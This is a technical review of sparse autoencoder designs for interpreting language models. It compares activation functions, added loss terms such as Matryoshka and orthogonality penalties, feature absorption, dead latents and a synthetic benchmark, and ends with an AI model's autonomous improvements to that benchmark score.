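The Gated SAE ablation study mentioned earlier used neuron activations from GELU-1L, a one-layer language model. Rajamanoharan and colleagues took a trained ReLU SAE, froze its encoder and decoder directions, and trained only a new scale and shift for the size of each active latent. This corrected the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to a Gated SAE of the same width. They concluded that most of the Gated SAE's advantage came from better encoder and decoder directions.

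The experiment does not quite establish that, because the corrected SAE still had the same active latents as the original on every input, including weak ones that a Gated SAE might have switched off. Some of the remaining gap could therefore come from better selection of which latents fire, even with the same directions. Rajamanoharan and colleagues thought it plausible that pruning the weak activations of ReLU SAEs would close part of the gap.

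They also compared the dictionaries without their encoders, using gradient pursuit to find the activations. The Gated dictionaries reconstructed better at most sparsity levels, but the best of them was only marginally better than the best ReLU dictionary. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from the encoder. Someone who mainly wants decoder columns that match single features may gain less from gating than the reconstruction results suggest.

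In the same test, gradient pursuit limited to 10 latents per input did better with a ReLU dictionary trained at an L0 of about 100 than with one trained under a stronger L1 penalty, at an L0 of about 10. This suggests that a strong L1 penalty worsens the dictionary as well as the activation sizes.

Other variations tested parts of the Gated design:

| Change to the Gated SAE | Effect on reconstruction at a given L0 |
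|---|---|
| The second reconstruction also trains the decoder | worse |
| No separate scale for the size | slightly worse |
| Separate encoder directions for gate and size | slightly worse, despite more parameters |

The first result supports keeping the L1 penalty away from the decoder.

When Gao and colleagues replaced the activation sizes with the best possible ones, both ReLU and TopK SAEs improved, but ReLU SAEs closed only part of their gap with TopK SAEs.

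### Reconstruction on language models

In 2024, each new design improved on the ReLU SAE. On Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, Gated SAEs often needed only half as many active latents as ReLU SAEs to preserve the language model's performance equally well. The ReLU SAEs in this comparison were made 50% wider to offset the extra computation used in Gated training. Gao and colleagues found that TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents had lower error than ReLU SAEs and about the same error as Gated SAEs. At an L0 of 128, TopK's advantage over ReLU grew with width.

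Rajamanoharan and colleagues then compared JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs with about 131,000 latents on three layers of Gemma 2 9B. They measured how much the language model's loss rose when the reconstruction replaced the original activations. At the same L0, JumpReLU did better than Gated and matched or slightly outperformed TopK.

SAEBench offers a more independent comparison, because Karvonen and colleagues trained all the designs on the same data in the same order. For SAEs with about 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B and an L0 below 100, BatchTopK preserved the model's performance best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU and Gated, with ReLU last. At an L0 between 100 and 500, most of the newer designs performed about equally well, and ReLU was still worse. The choice between newer designs therefore matters most for reconstruction when few latents may be active. TopK beat JumpReLU in that low-L0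 range, the reverse of their order on Gemma 2 9B, so their ranking may depend on the model or the training recipe.

### Whether the latents are easier to interpret

Gated SAEs reconstruct activations better than ReLU SAEs, but human raters found their latents only slightly more interpretable, if at all. Raters judged 342 latents from the two kinds of SAE as interpretable, maybe interpretable or not interpretable. On a scale from 0 to 2, Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. A test of whether Gated latents were more interpretable gave p = 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

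Ratings of JumpReLU, TopK and Gated latents on Gemma 2 9B were also similar. Five raters judged 405 latents in total, 135 for each design. This is enough to rule out a large difference in the share of interpretable latents, but a difference of 10 percentage points between two designs could easily go unnoticed.

Automated scoring of the same designs covered far more latents, 1,000 from each of 154 SAEs. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations was slightly higher for JumpReLU than for Gated SAEs, but this difference was much smaller than the variation among latents of the same design. A language model wrote a description of each latent and then used it to predict activations on the same text, so the test could not detect descriptions that fail on new text.

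The evidence is clearer that TopK latents are easier to describe than ReLU latents. Gao and colleagues automatically described each latent with a set of short token patterns that could include wildcards. At the same width and a similar L0, the patterns for TopK latents had more than 1.5 times the recall of those for ReLU latents and slightly lower precision (at least 0.9 times as high). Gao and colleagues attribute this to TopK removing weak, spurious activations. The method captures only simple patterns, though, so it provides little evidence about latents for abstract concepts.

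SAEBench tests more directly whether SAEs keep concepts apart. One test measures absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate because a more specific one activates in its place. Another changes one fact about an entity, such as the country Paris is in, and checks that other facts, such as the language spoken there, stay the same. Two more tests disable the latents for one concept and measure the effect on classifiers for others. Karvonen and colleagues found that ReLU SAEs did worse than every other design on all four tests.

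But the ranking on reconstruction did not predict the ranking on these tests. P-annealing, which gradually changes the L1 penalty into one closer to a count of active latents, had consistently less absorption than Gated, although it reconstructed activations less well. ReLU SAEs with about 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 gave the best overall result for classifying texts with a single latent. This is weak evidence for ReLU, because that L0 is unusually high and the classification scores of all the SAEs were similar.

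JumpReLU and TopK SAEs also have more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs do, and these latents tend to be harder to interpret. On Gemma 2 9B they made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary (fewer than 80 latents), so a random sample of latents would almost never include one. But 80 such latents would account for at least 8 active latents on an average token, a noticeable share when L0 is below 100.

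### The case for ReLU

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) questions whether the newer designs produce more monosemantic latents. It tests SAEs on words with several meanings. A word's strongest latent should be the same in two sentences only if the word has the same meaning in both. On GPT-2 Small, ReLU had the highest F1 score, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK, although one caption in the appendix contradicts the main text and ranks JumpReLU first.

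The SAEs differed greatly in sparsity. L0 was 531 for the ReLU SAE, between 729 and 831 for the JumpReLU SAEs, and 190 and 383 for two of the TopK SAEs. These values are very high for a layer with 768 dimensions, and far above those that designers usually choose. The JumpReLU SAEs were also, oddly, less sparse than the ReLU SAE, even though their threshold is meant to remove weak activations. The ranking may therefore reflect the different L0 values or the training settings, and it is weak evidence about SAEs with an L0 of 50 or 100.

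The F1 score is also a poor guide here. The meaning is the same in half of the 1,112 sentence pairs, and F1 counts these as the positive cases. An SAE whose strongest latent was the same for every input would distinguish no meanings, but it would still have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. The public SAEs that Minegishi and colleagues tested on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B scored lower, at 0.59 and 0.60.

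Their broader point still holds, because the other comparisons also show that lower error at a given L0 does not guarantee more monosemantic latents. But this experiment is not a good reason to return to ReLU with L1. The tests of concept separation favour the newer designs but give little reason to prefer one of them over another. It is reasonable to choose among them by how easily L0 can be set and how much compute training takes. TopK and BatchTopK make it easy to hold L0 fixed in a comparison, while JumpReLU avoids the sorting that TopK requires and the second reconstruction that Gated requires.

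### What each activation function assumes about concepts

A different explanation for the mixed results is that no activation function suits every concept. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that a latent can be monosemantic only if the region of activation space where it fires matches the region its concept occupies. The activation function limits the shapes of the regions where latents can fire, so each design will miss concepts whose regions have other shapes.

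A ReLU latent fires when e · h + b is positive, which means h is on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU moves the boundary but keeps it flat. With either function, a latent can isolate a concept only if a single flat boundary separates it from everything else. Suppose four concepts lie along one direction, at distances 0, 1, 2 and 3. A latent can fire only for the concept at 3, but no latent can fire only for the concept at 2. Two latents with thresholds at 1.5 and 2.5 would together identify the concept at 2, but neither would represent it alone.

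TopK activates the k latents with the highest scores. If the encoder has no biases, doubling the activation vector doubles all the scores and leaves their order unchanged. The set of active latents then depends only on the vector's direction, so using TopK assumes that concepts differ by angle. It also assumes that all concepts need the same number of latents, but a concept that varies in many dimensions may need more than k.

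Hindupur and colleagues tested both claims on synthetic clusters, each standing for one concept. In two dimensions, ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but never exceeded 0.5 for a cluster that no straight line could separate. A latent that fired on every point in three equally large clusters and nowhere else would also score 0.5, with a recall of 1 and a precision of one third. TopK did fairly poorly on both clusters.

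The second experiment used five clusters that varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK SAEs explained at least 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than its number of dimensions. The other designs used more latents for clusters with more dimensions, and nearly always explained at least 80% of the variance.

They also built SpaDE, an SAE without these two restrictions. It scores each latent by how close the activation vector is to a learned point, then subtracts a common threshold from the scores and sets negative results to zero. It chooses the threshold so that the activations sum to 1, which lets the number of active latents vary. SpaDE reached an F1 of 1 on both clusters in the two-dimensional test. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes the underlying difference as whether a method treats concepts as directions or points. Directions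 can extend a reconstruction without limit, while points keep it within the region they enclose.

The comparisons on language models support parts of this argument. BatchTopK, which can vary the number of latents between inputs, reconstructed better than TopK on Gemma-2-2B, as the argument predicts. But this advantage could also arise because some inputs contain more features than others. JumpReLU can vary the number too, yet it did worse than TopK in the same comparison. ReLU and JumpReLU have the same flat boundaries but performed very differently on concept separation, so the penalty and the training method must also matter.

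More direct evidence comes from two trained models. SpaDE had the highest F1 scores for parts of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, and for ten classes of image in the vision model DINOv2. However, these tests compare each latent with a whole class, so a monosemantic latent that fires only for fish fins would have a low F1 for a class of fish. The concepts tested were also mutually exclusive, whereas a sentence can be French, polite and about cooking at once. When features add together as separate directions, a flat boundary is a natural way to detect each one. The argument is most convincing for concepts known to have another shape, such as the circles for days and months, but it is unclear how many concepts in a language model have such shapes.

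### Known failures and their signs

| Option | What the designer controls | Known failure | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | λ, which determines L0 indirectly | shrinkage and many weak, spurious activations | γ is below 1, and the best activation sizes for the fixed decoder are larger than the encoder's |
| Gated | λ on the gate, which determines L0 indirectly | many dead latents with the original L1 loss, unless training periodically restarts them | the share of latents that never fire rises during training |
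| TopK | the exact number of active latents per input | too few latents for complex inputs and too many for simple ones | error is concentrated in complex inputs, and unrelated latents fire weakly on simple ones |
| BatchTopK | the average number of active latents in a training batch | the fixed threshold used after training may not suit new text | L0 on new text differs from the chosen k |
| JumpReLU | λ for each active latent, or a target L0 | some latents fire very often and are hard to interpret | latents are active on more than 10% of tokens |
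| Matching pursuit | the number of steps, or the size of the final remainder | an early choice of a combined latent that later steps cannot undo | the first latent chosen for two co-occurring concepts is a mixture of both |

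## Adding loss terms and constraints

Limiting the number of active latents doesn't determine which concepts they represent, so researchers have added other loss terms and constraints to SAE training, each aimed at a particular fault. Many tests of these additions measure reconstruction, dead latents or agreement between seeds, but an SAE can improve on all three without its latents becoming more monosemantic.

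### Absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hierarchy in which a child feature, "short", is never active without its parent feature, "starts with S". An SAE with a separate latent for each feature needs two active latents to represent the word "short". It can produce the same reconstruction with only one by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent's decoder column and keeping the "starts with S" latent inactive on that word. This is called feature absorption, and it is hard to spot because the parent latent's strongest examples still all start with S.

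If the parent is active on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, separate latents for the two features require an average of 0.30 active latents per input, and absorption reduces this to 0.25. In a TopK SAE, absorption leaves room for another latent whenever the child is present.

Chanin and colleagues also prove that partial absorption lowers the L1 penalty. Let w₁ and w₂ be the perpendicular directions of the parent and the child, and let δ be the degree of absorption. The parent latent's encoder row becomes w₁ − δw₂, and the child latent's decoder column becomes w₂ + δw₁. The reconstruction is exact for every δ from 0 to 1. In their proof, the child's decoder column gets longer as δ increases, which exaggerates the reduction in the penalty, so the table below rescales the column to length one.

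| On an input with both features | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent latent's activation | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Child latent's activation | 1 | 1.12 | 1.41 |
| Active latents | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| L1 penalty, divided by λ | 2 | 1.62 | 1.41 |
| Cosine similarity of the two decoder columns | 0 | 0.45 | 0.71 |

A penalty on the number of active latents rewards only complete absorption, while L1 rewards every step towards it.

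To test what causes absorption, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on four perpendicular features. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all of them. They then made one feature (the child) occur only together with another (the parent), without changing how often either occurred. The parent latent stopped firing whenever the child was present, and the other two latents remained correct. When the child also occurred alone 5% of the time, absorption was partial, and the parent latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both features were present.

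They found the same pattern in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. One latent detects tokens starting with S (F1 score of 0.81), but it doesn't fire on "short", where a latent for that word fires instead. Knocking out the "short" latent greatly weakened the language model's preference for the correct first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" direction from the "short" latent, knocking it out no longer had a significant effect.

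They measure absorption on tokens whose first letter a linear classifier identifies correctly. The absorption rate is the share of these tokens on which none of the latents for that letter fire and a single other latent carries the letter's direction, which they confirm by knocking out that latent. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and at lower L0, and every language model SAE they tested showed some absorption. The rate probably underestimates absorption because it misses cases where the letter's own latents still fire weakly or where several other latents share the letter's direction.

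### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the reconstruction term to make absorption costly. Their SAE has to reconstruct each input several times, using only the first m₁ latents, then the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary:

loss = ‖h − ĥ(first m₁ latents)‖² + ‖h − ĥ(first m₂ latents)‖² + … + ‖h − ĥ(all latents)‖²

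plus a small term against dead latents. In their main experiment the sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

Suppose the latent for "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 and the latent for "short" comes later. On the word "short", with both features at strength 1, the smallest reconstruction should include "starts with S" and miss only "short", for a squared error of 1. If the "short" latent has absorbed "starts with S", the smallest reconstruction misses both features and the error is 2. Every reconstruction that includes the "starts with S" latent but not the "short" latent adds this extra error.

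The nested loss therefore discourages absorption only when the parent and child latents are in different groups. The last group in this SAE holds 34,816 latents, more than half of the dictionary, and the loss does not discourage absorption among them. Bussmann and colleagues also tried drawing new group sizes at random for each batch, which can separate any two latents, but the results were similar or slightly worse.

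They trained the SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with the same data order and training settings as the SAEBench designs. The table compares them with BatchTopK at an L0 of 40.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed to detect a first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Matryoshka SAEs also did better at removing one concept without disturbing others, and descriptions of their latents were about as accurate as those of BatchTopK latents. Their effect on the language model's own loss was similar to BatchTopK's at higher L0. With five groups, training took about 50% longer.

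These comparisons isolate the effect of the nested loss well, because a BatchTopK SAE is a Matryoshka SAE with a single group. Bussmann and colleagues also varied the loss itself. Giving the smaller reconstructions less weight, or using three groups instead of five, preserved the language model's performance better but increased absorption. Using ten groups reduced absorption slightly further but made language model performance worse and descriptions less accurate. Preventing the larger reconstructions from influencing how the earlier latents trained reduced absorption at low L0 but made the SAE worse at sparse probing and at removing unwanted concepts.

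The evidence concerns concept separation as well as reconstruction, although the absorption test covers only first letters. In the toy experiment, the Matryoshka SAE recovered a tree of 20 features that an ordinary SAE distorted, but it also had an adaptive penalty that steered L0 towards the true value, so the Matryoshka design may not explain all of the improvement.

The nested loss still encourages hedging, because a group of 2,048 latents is a narrow SAE. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the design doesn't guarantee the same latents across training runs or sparsity levels. On models trained to play chess, Bussmann and colleagues found that it had no clear advantage over other designs and did slightly worse at high L0.

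### Overlapping decoder columns

Absorption makes decoder columns overlap, as the last row of the first table shows. Merging two independent concepts does too. For example, a latent for "blue square" has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with one for "blue". *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) tries to prevent both by penalising high cosine similarity between latents. Comparing every pair in an SAE with 65,536 latents would take about 2.1 billion comparisons, but the compute needed for the *OrtSAE* procedure grows only linearly with the number of latents.

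*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) adds a similar penalty to a TopK SAE, the sum of the squared dot products between different decoder columns. The penalty is meant to let researchers change one latent with little effect on the others. Dot products, unlike cosine similarities, depend on the columns' lengths, so if training can shorten every column and raise the activations to compensate, it can lower the penalty without changing the angles between columns.

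It matters which directions the penalty separates. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) penalises overlap between one latent's encoder row and another's decoder column. In the absorption example, the parent's encoder row and the child's decoder column have the dot product

(w₁ − δw₂) · (w₂ + δw₁) = δ − δ = 0

whatever the degree of absorption. The reverse pairing, w₂ · w₁, is also zero. A penalty of this kind therefore can't detect this form of absorption, while a penalty on decoder overlap can.

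True features can overlap, so a strong penalty on decoder overlap could push latents away from the directions the model uses. In Prieto and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, for example, related words shared directions. Lower overlap also doesn't show that the penalty made latents more monosemantic, because the penalty reduces overlap directly. Testing that would require training with and without the penalty at the same width and L0, then measuring absorption or the detection of known features.

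In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that OrtSAE addresses absorption only indirectly, because absorption is a problem with when latents fire. Their penalty uses activations from a whole batch. It pairs each latent with its most similar neighbour, takes the square root of each one's summed squared activations over the batch, and adds the two results.

Suppose that, in a batch of 100 inputs, the parent occurs alone on 20 and with the child on 5, always at strength 1.

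| | Separate latents | Complete absorption |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty, divided by λ | 20 + 5 + 5 = 30 | 20 + 5 × 1.41 = 27.1 |
| Batch penalty | √25 + √5 = 7.24 | √20 + √10 = 7.63 |

L1 favours absorption and the batch penalty opposes it, but the batch penalty is lowest, at 7.07, when the child latent absorbs a third of the parent, so on its own it would encourage slight absorption. The full loss multiplies the batch penalty by the squared cosine similarity of the two decoder columns, which is zero when they are perpendicular. Jin and colleagues report less splitting and absorption without worse reconstruction. Any improvement could come from the batch penalty or from pushing the columns apart, since their loss combines both.

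### Dead latents

A latent that never fires has no effect on the reconstruction, so the reconstruction error provides no gradient that could revive it. Bricken and colleagues addressed this with resampling, in which they periodically reinitialized dead latents during training to point towards inputs that the SAE reconstructed badly.

Gao and colleagues instead added an auxiliary loss. They count a latent as dead if it hasn't fired for about 10 million tokens. The 512 dead latents with the highest scores reconstruct the main SAE's error, h − ĥ, and the squared error of this reconstruction is added to the loss with a weight of 1/32. Dead latents thus receive a gradient towards reconstructing what the SAE currently misses. This adds about 10% to the computation. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applies a similar loss to latents that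 fire too rarely but are not yet dead.

Minegishi and colleagues found that the number of dead latents rose much less with an auxiliary loss than without one. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), which also uses an auxiliary loss, no recorded checkpoint had more than 3 dead latents out of 16,384. That result doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because all the runs used it.

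The number of living latents is weak evidence of monosemanticity, because a revived latent may represent a missing feature but may also split or copy an existing one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso provide more direct evidence from synthetic data whose true features are known. At an L0 of 15, many latents stayed dead despite the auxiliary loss, especially in Matryoshka SAEs. Adapting the auxiliary loss to the nested design left fewer dead latents and improved the SAE on measures based on the known features. Most of the "dead" latents still fired, but extremely rarely, which suggests that training had settled in a poor local minimum.

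### Decoder length

The L1 penalty needs a constraint on scale. Without one, training can shrink the activations and lengthen the decoder columns to compensate. This can make the penalty negligible for any λ, leaving little pressure towards sparse activations.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, describe two solutions. One is to rescale each decoder column to length one after every training step. This needs some care with the common optimiser Adam, which bases each step partly on earlier gradients. The other is to multiply each activation by the length of its decoder column within the penalty:

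penalty = λ(z₁‖d₁‖ + z₂‖d₂‖ + … + zₙ‖dₙ‖)

An activation of 2 with a column of length 1 now receives the same penalty as an activation of 1 with a column of length 2. The algebra shows that an L1 penalty requires one of these solutions, but gives no reason to expect more monosemantic latents from one than from the other.

### Encoder and decoder directions that disagree

Brzozowski and Chung call the dot product of a latent's encoder row and decoder column its alignment score. Without biases, a latent acting alone can exactly reconstruct an input that is a multiple of its decoder column only if this score is 1. In published SAEs for three language models, the scores formed two groups, one of well-aligned latents and one near zero. Latents with higher scores tended to have a closer match in a larger SAE (a correlation of 0.65) and more accurate automated descriptions (0.32).

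Their method, Aligned Training, fixes every alignment score at 1. Training adjusts a free vector a for each latent and computes the encoder row as

e = a + (1 − a · d)d / ‖d‖²

For example, if d = (1, 0) and a = (0.3, 0.5), then e = (1, 0.5). The formula fixes the part of e along d but leaves the rest free, so the encoder can still learn to subtract interference from other features. Weight tying, an older and stricter constraint, makes the encoder row equal to the decoder column. In their tests, it also led to fewer dead latents but worsened reconstruction.

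Brzozowski and Chung trained SAEs with and without the constraint on 50 million tokens, using one layer each of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. At the same L0, ReLU SAEs trained with the constraint reconstructed better than those trained without it. The share of dead latents in the smallest dictionaries fell from about 20% to almost zero, without resampling or an auxiliary loss. SAEs from different seeds also had more similar decoder columns.

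These experiments isolate the constraint's effect on reconstruction, dead latents and stability. The only test of concept separation, which removes the latents for a misleading concept, such as gender, from a classifier that should predict something else, such as profession, gave mixed results. Aligned SAEs did better on Pythia at every L0. On Gemma they did slightly worse up to an L0 of about 110 and better above it. Brzozowski and Chung interpret this as a growing benefit when the SAE has to be more selective, but a higher L0 makes an SAE less selective, so the result suggests the opposite.

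Aligned Training also can't be expected to prevent absorption. In the earlier example, the alignment scores are (w₁ − δw₂) · w₁ = 1 for the parent and w₂ · (w₂ + δw₁) = 1 for the child, so both latents satisfy the constraint at any degree of absorption. Weight tying would rule out this pattern, because the parent's encoder row differs from its decoder column here.

### Unusually large activations

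Some language models produce enormous values in a few dimensions at a few tokens, often the first. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these values made a single direction account for 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models they studied. This makes reconstruction scores misleading. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction.

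It also affects which latents look important. The dominant direction at strength a could be represented by one latent, or by two latents that each have activation a and decoder columns 60 degrees to either side of it, because their perpendicular components cancel. Training a TopK SAE doesn't favor the single latent, and many such pairs work equally well, so different seeds give different pairs. Ablating one latent of a pair leaves the other's perpendicular component uncancelled, which can badly damage the language model's predictions. The ablated latent then ranks as very important even though its direction depends largely on the seed.

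Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much ablating each one raised the language model's loss. They then checked whether each of the top 50 had a counterpart in another run with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In TopK SAEs for GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 had no counterpart, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents.

An L1 penalty should help, because the pair's activations add up to 2a, while the single latent's activation is only a. Gated SAEs have an L1 penalty on the gate, but it doesn't train the scale and bias that set the size of an activation. Delisle and Tan therefore added a second penalty to Gated SAEs with 3,072 latents on the middle layer of GPT-2. This penalty is β times the sum of the final activations, and they varied which parameters it could change.

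| β | What the added penalty trains | Agreement on the top 50 | L0 | Unexplained variance outside the dominant direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | 11% | 56.8 | 15.7% |
| 0.1 | everything that affects the activations | 92% | 55.1 | 14.7% |
| 0.1 | only the scale and bias for size | 89% | 54.9 | 14.7% |
| 0.1 | only the shared encoder | 10% | 55.0 | 14.8% |
| 0.3 | everything that affects the activations | 98% | 59.9 | 14.6% |

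In an ablation study of stability, penalising the size parameters accounted for nearly all of the gain in agreement. Training only the shared encoder improved reconstruction almost as much but left agreement unchanged, so better reconstruction doesn't explain the gain.

Greater agreement between seeds doesn't show that the latents became more monosemantic, and a parallel experiment with TopK SAEs gives a reason to doubt that they did. In that experiment, a β of 0.3 raised agreement from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in L0 or reconstruction. But the number of latents partly aligned with the dominant direction rose from 65 to about 1,300 out of 3,072, whereas the argument for the penalty predicts a decrease.

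The right β also depends on the training recipe. In another set of GPT-2 runs, the same β of 0.3 left only 53 latents alive, with an L0 of 0.05.

Delisle and Tan's preferred remedy is to remove the dominant direction from the activations before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards, which leaves the sparsity objective unchanged. In the affected models, this raised agreement on the top 50 from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% and improved reconstruction outside the dominant direction. For an existing SAE, excluding the latents aligned with that direction from the ranking worked about as well.

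They tested the meaning of the latents only for this remedy, not for the added penalty. Automated descriptions of the 100 most important latents became more accurate in GPT-2, Qwen and the three Pythia models tested, but less accurate in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The average accuracy of sparse probes using 20 latents per task changed by less than one percentage point in every model. Much of the improvement in descriptions may therefore come from a change in which latents rank in the top 100, rather than from the dictionary as a whole representing concepts better.

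## Running a controlled comparison on synthetic data

Experimenters choose the features in synthetic data, so they can check directly whether a new penalty or activation function brought the latents closer to those features, which they can't do on a language model. The comparison still needs careful controls. When two teams ran SAEs on the same synthetic benchmark, the design that ranked first for one team ranked last for the other.

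### The procedure

Suppose the question is whether the nested loss of a Matryoshka SAE helps it recover features.

1. Write a program that generates activation vectors from known features and records which features are active on each input.
2. Train a baseline SAE and a second SAE that differs from it in one factor, here the nested loss. Give both the same number of inputs in the same order.
3. Match L0, and check it again on fresh data.
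4. Repeat the pair at several values of L0, because two designs may do best at different ones.
5. Repeat everything with at least five seeds.
6. Report recovery of the features (MCC, uniqueness, precision, recall and F1) separately from reconstruction.
7. Change the data, for example by removing the correlations, and see whether the result holds.

If the two SAEs in each pair share a seed, one can analyze the differences between their scores. With five pairs, the 95% confidence interval is the mean difference plus or minus 1.24 times the standard deviation of the differences. Single runs are much weaker evidence, because by Chanin's formula two single scores must differ by about 3.9 times the standard deviation between repeats, estimated from five repeats.

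An equal training budget doesn't guarantee that training has finished. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained the toy model of Elhage and colleagues with 20 features and 20 dimensions, so each feature could have its own dimension. At a density of 0.01, about 82% of the features still seemed to share dimensions after 1,500 steps, but none did after 8,000. Rare features take longer to learn, so a comparison that stops early may favour whichever design learns fastest.

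The scores need controls too. Chanin included an "oracle" SAE with the true directions and the true activations, SAEs with random weights, and a trained SAE whose decoder columns he had shuffled among the latents. Shuffling leaves the MCC unchanged because all the columns are still there. F1 should collapse, though, because each latent now fires for one feature while its decoder column points along another. The oracle should rank first on any sensible score, but it ranked below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on a synthetic version of SAEBench's spurious correlation removal test.

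### SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. To make one activation vector, the generator draws a random number for each feature, with mild correlations between the numbers, and activates the features whose numbers exceed a threshold. The threshold depends on the feature's density, which ranges from 0.4 down to 0.0005. About two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, each with three levels below the root and four children per parent. The generator switches off every feature whose parent is inactive and keeps at most one child of each parent active. It then draws a strength for each active feature and adds up the features' directions, weighted by strength. On average, 34 features are active in each vector.

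The directions are fairly crowded. A feature's cosine similarity with its closest neighbour averages about 0.15, roughly what Chanin and Garriga-Alonso would expect if a model the size of Gemma-2-2B had a billion features.

The comparison covered five SAE designs (ReLU with L1, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and matching pursuit), each with 4,096 latents and trained on 200 million inputs, at L0 values from 15 to 45 with five seeds for each. The SAEs deliberately had fewer latents than the data had features, since this is probably also true of SAEs for language models. For the L1 and JumpReLU designs, a controller raised the penalty coefficient when L0 was above the target and lowered it when L0 was below. Training one SAE takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single H100 GPU, so running five seeds is practical.

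Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best, with a peak F1 of about 0.88, but reconstructed poorly. Matching pursuit explained the most variance but had poor MCC and F1. JumpReLU and BatchTopK were in between and almost equal. Choosing a dictionary by reconstruction would therefore have picked one of the worst at recovering features.

The comparison is good evidence about the designs as trained, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the nested loss, because the Matryoshka SAEs also had an auxiliary loss adapted to their groups. Their groups, which ended at 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents, also happened to suit the data well. The trees have 128 features at the top level, 640 in the top two levels and 2,688 in the top three, and nobody has such counts to guide the choice of groups for a language model.

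The supervised probes, which had a mean F1 of 0.974, had an advantage besides their labels. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried 499 thresholds for each probe and kept the one with the highest F1, while an SAE latent counted as firing at any activation above zero. Ignoring the SAE's weak activations might alone close part of the gap.

### Changing the data

A further set of experiments changed one property of the data at a time. L0 was 25 except where it was scaled along with the densities.

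| Property | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition | 256 to 1,536 dimensions | with fewer dimensions, variance explained falls for every design except matching pursuit |
| Correlation strength | from none to 2.5 times the standard scale | variance explained rises for all but Matryoshka, and F1 falls slightly |
| Number of correlation patterns | 1 to 100 | almost none |
| Density | all densities multiplied by the same factor | same ranking |
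| Variation in strength | standard deviation 0.5 to 10 | MCC rises, while F1 and variance explained fall |
| Hierarchy | two children per feature and six levels below the root | same ranking |

As the space became more crowded, matching pursuit explained more of the variance, but its MCC and F1 fell. A rough calculation suggests that chance matches between columns and inputs are the reason. In 256 dimensions, the best of 4,096 random columns would account for about 5% of a typical vector's squared length, compared with less than 1% in 1,536 dimensions. Matching pursuit picks a new column after each subtraction, so it can use such matches 25 times in a row, whether or not the columns correspond to features.

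The correlation result fits the earlier experiments on hedging. The effect was small here, probably because the trees already impose much stronger correlations than the randomly added ones. Matryoshka was an exception on variance explained, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute to dead latents.

When strengths were very uneven, the plain L1 design had the highest MCC, and the researchers don't know why. In the hierarchy experiment, Matryoshka stayed ahead on trees that matched its group sizes less closely, which suggests that its lead didn't depend on a close match. But the experiment changed more than tree depth. If the total number of features stayed the same, the share belonging to a tree rose from 66% to 99%.

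### From 0.88 to 0.97

The score of 0.88 did not stand for long. In the post *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (2026), Chanin describes setting the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 to improve SAEs on this benchmark, with occasional hints. Within about two days F1 had reached 0.97, level with the probes, and MCC had risen from 0.78 to 0.84. Five changes to the Matryoshka SAE produced the gain:

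- Training starts with a higher k and lowers it to the target, which agrees with the earlier finding that it is safer to approach the right L0 from above.
- The smaller groups learn from their own reconstruction and the full one, but not from those in between.
- The SAE sorts its latents by how often they fire before forming the groups.
- The encoder makes a second pass.
- Inputs with a large error count slightly more in the loss. This helped very little.

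The second pass subtracts the first reconstruction from the input, runs the encoder on the remainder, adds 0.3 times the result to the original scores and selects latents again. In the earlier example, A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.8 and only A is present. If both fire at first, with scores of 1 and 0.8, the second pass lowers the scores to 0.81 and 0.56, which makes B easier to exclude. Using more than three passes raised the variance explained but made the latents match the true features less closely, much as matching pursuit did.

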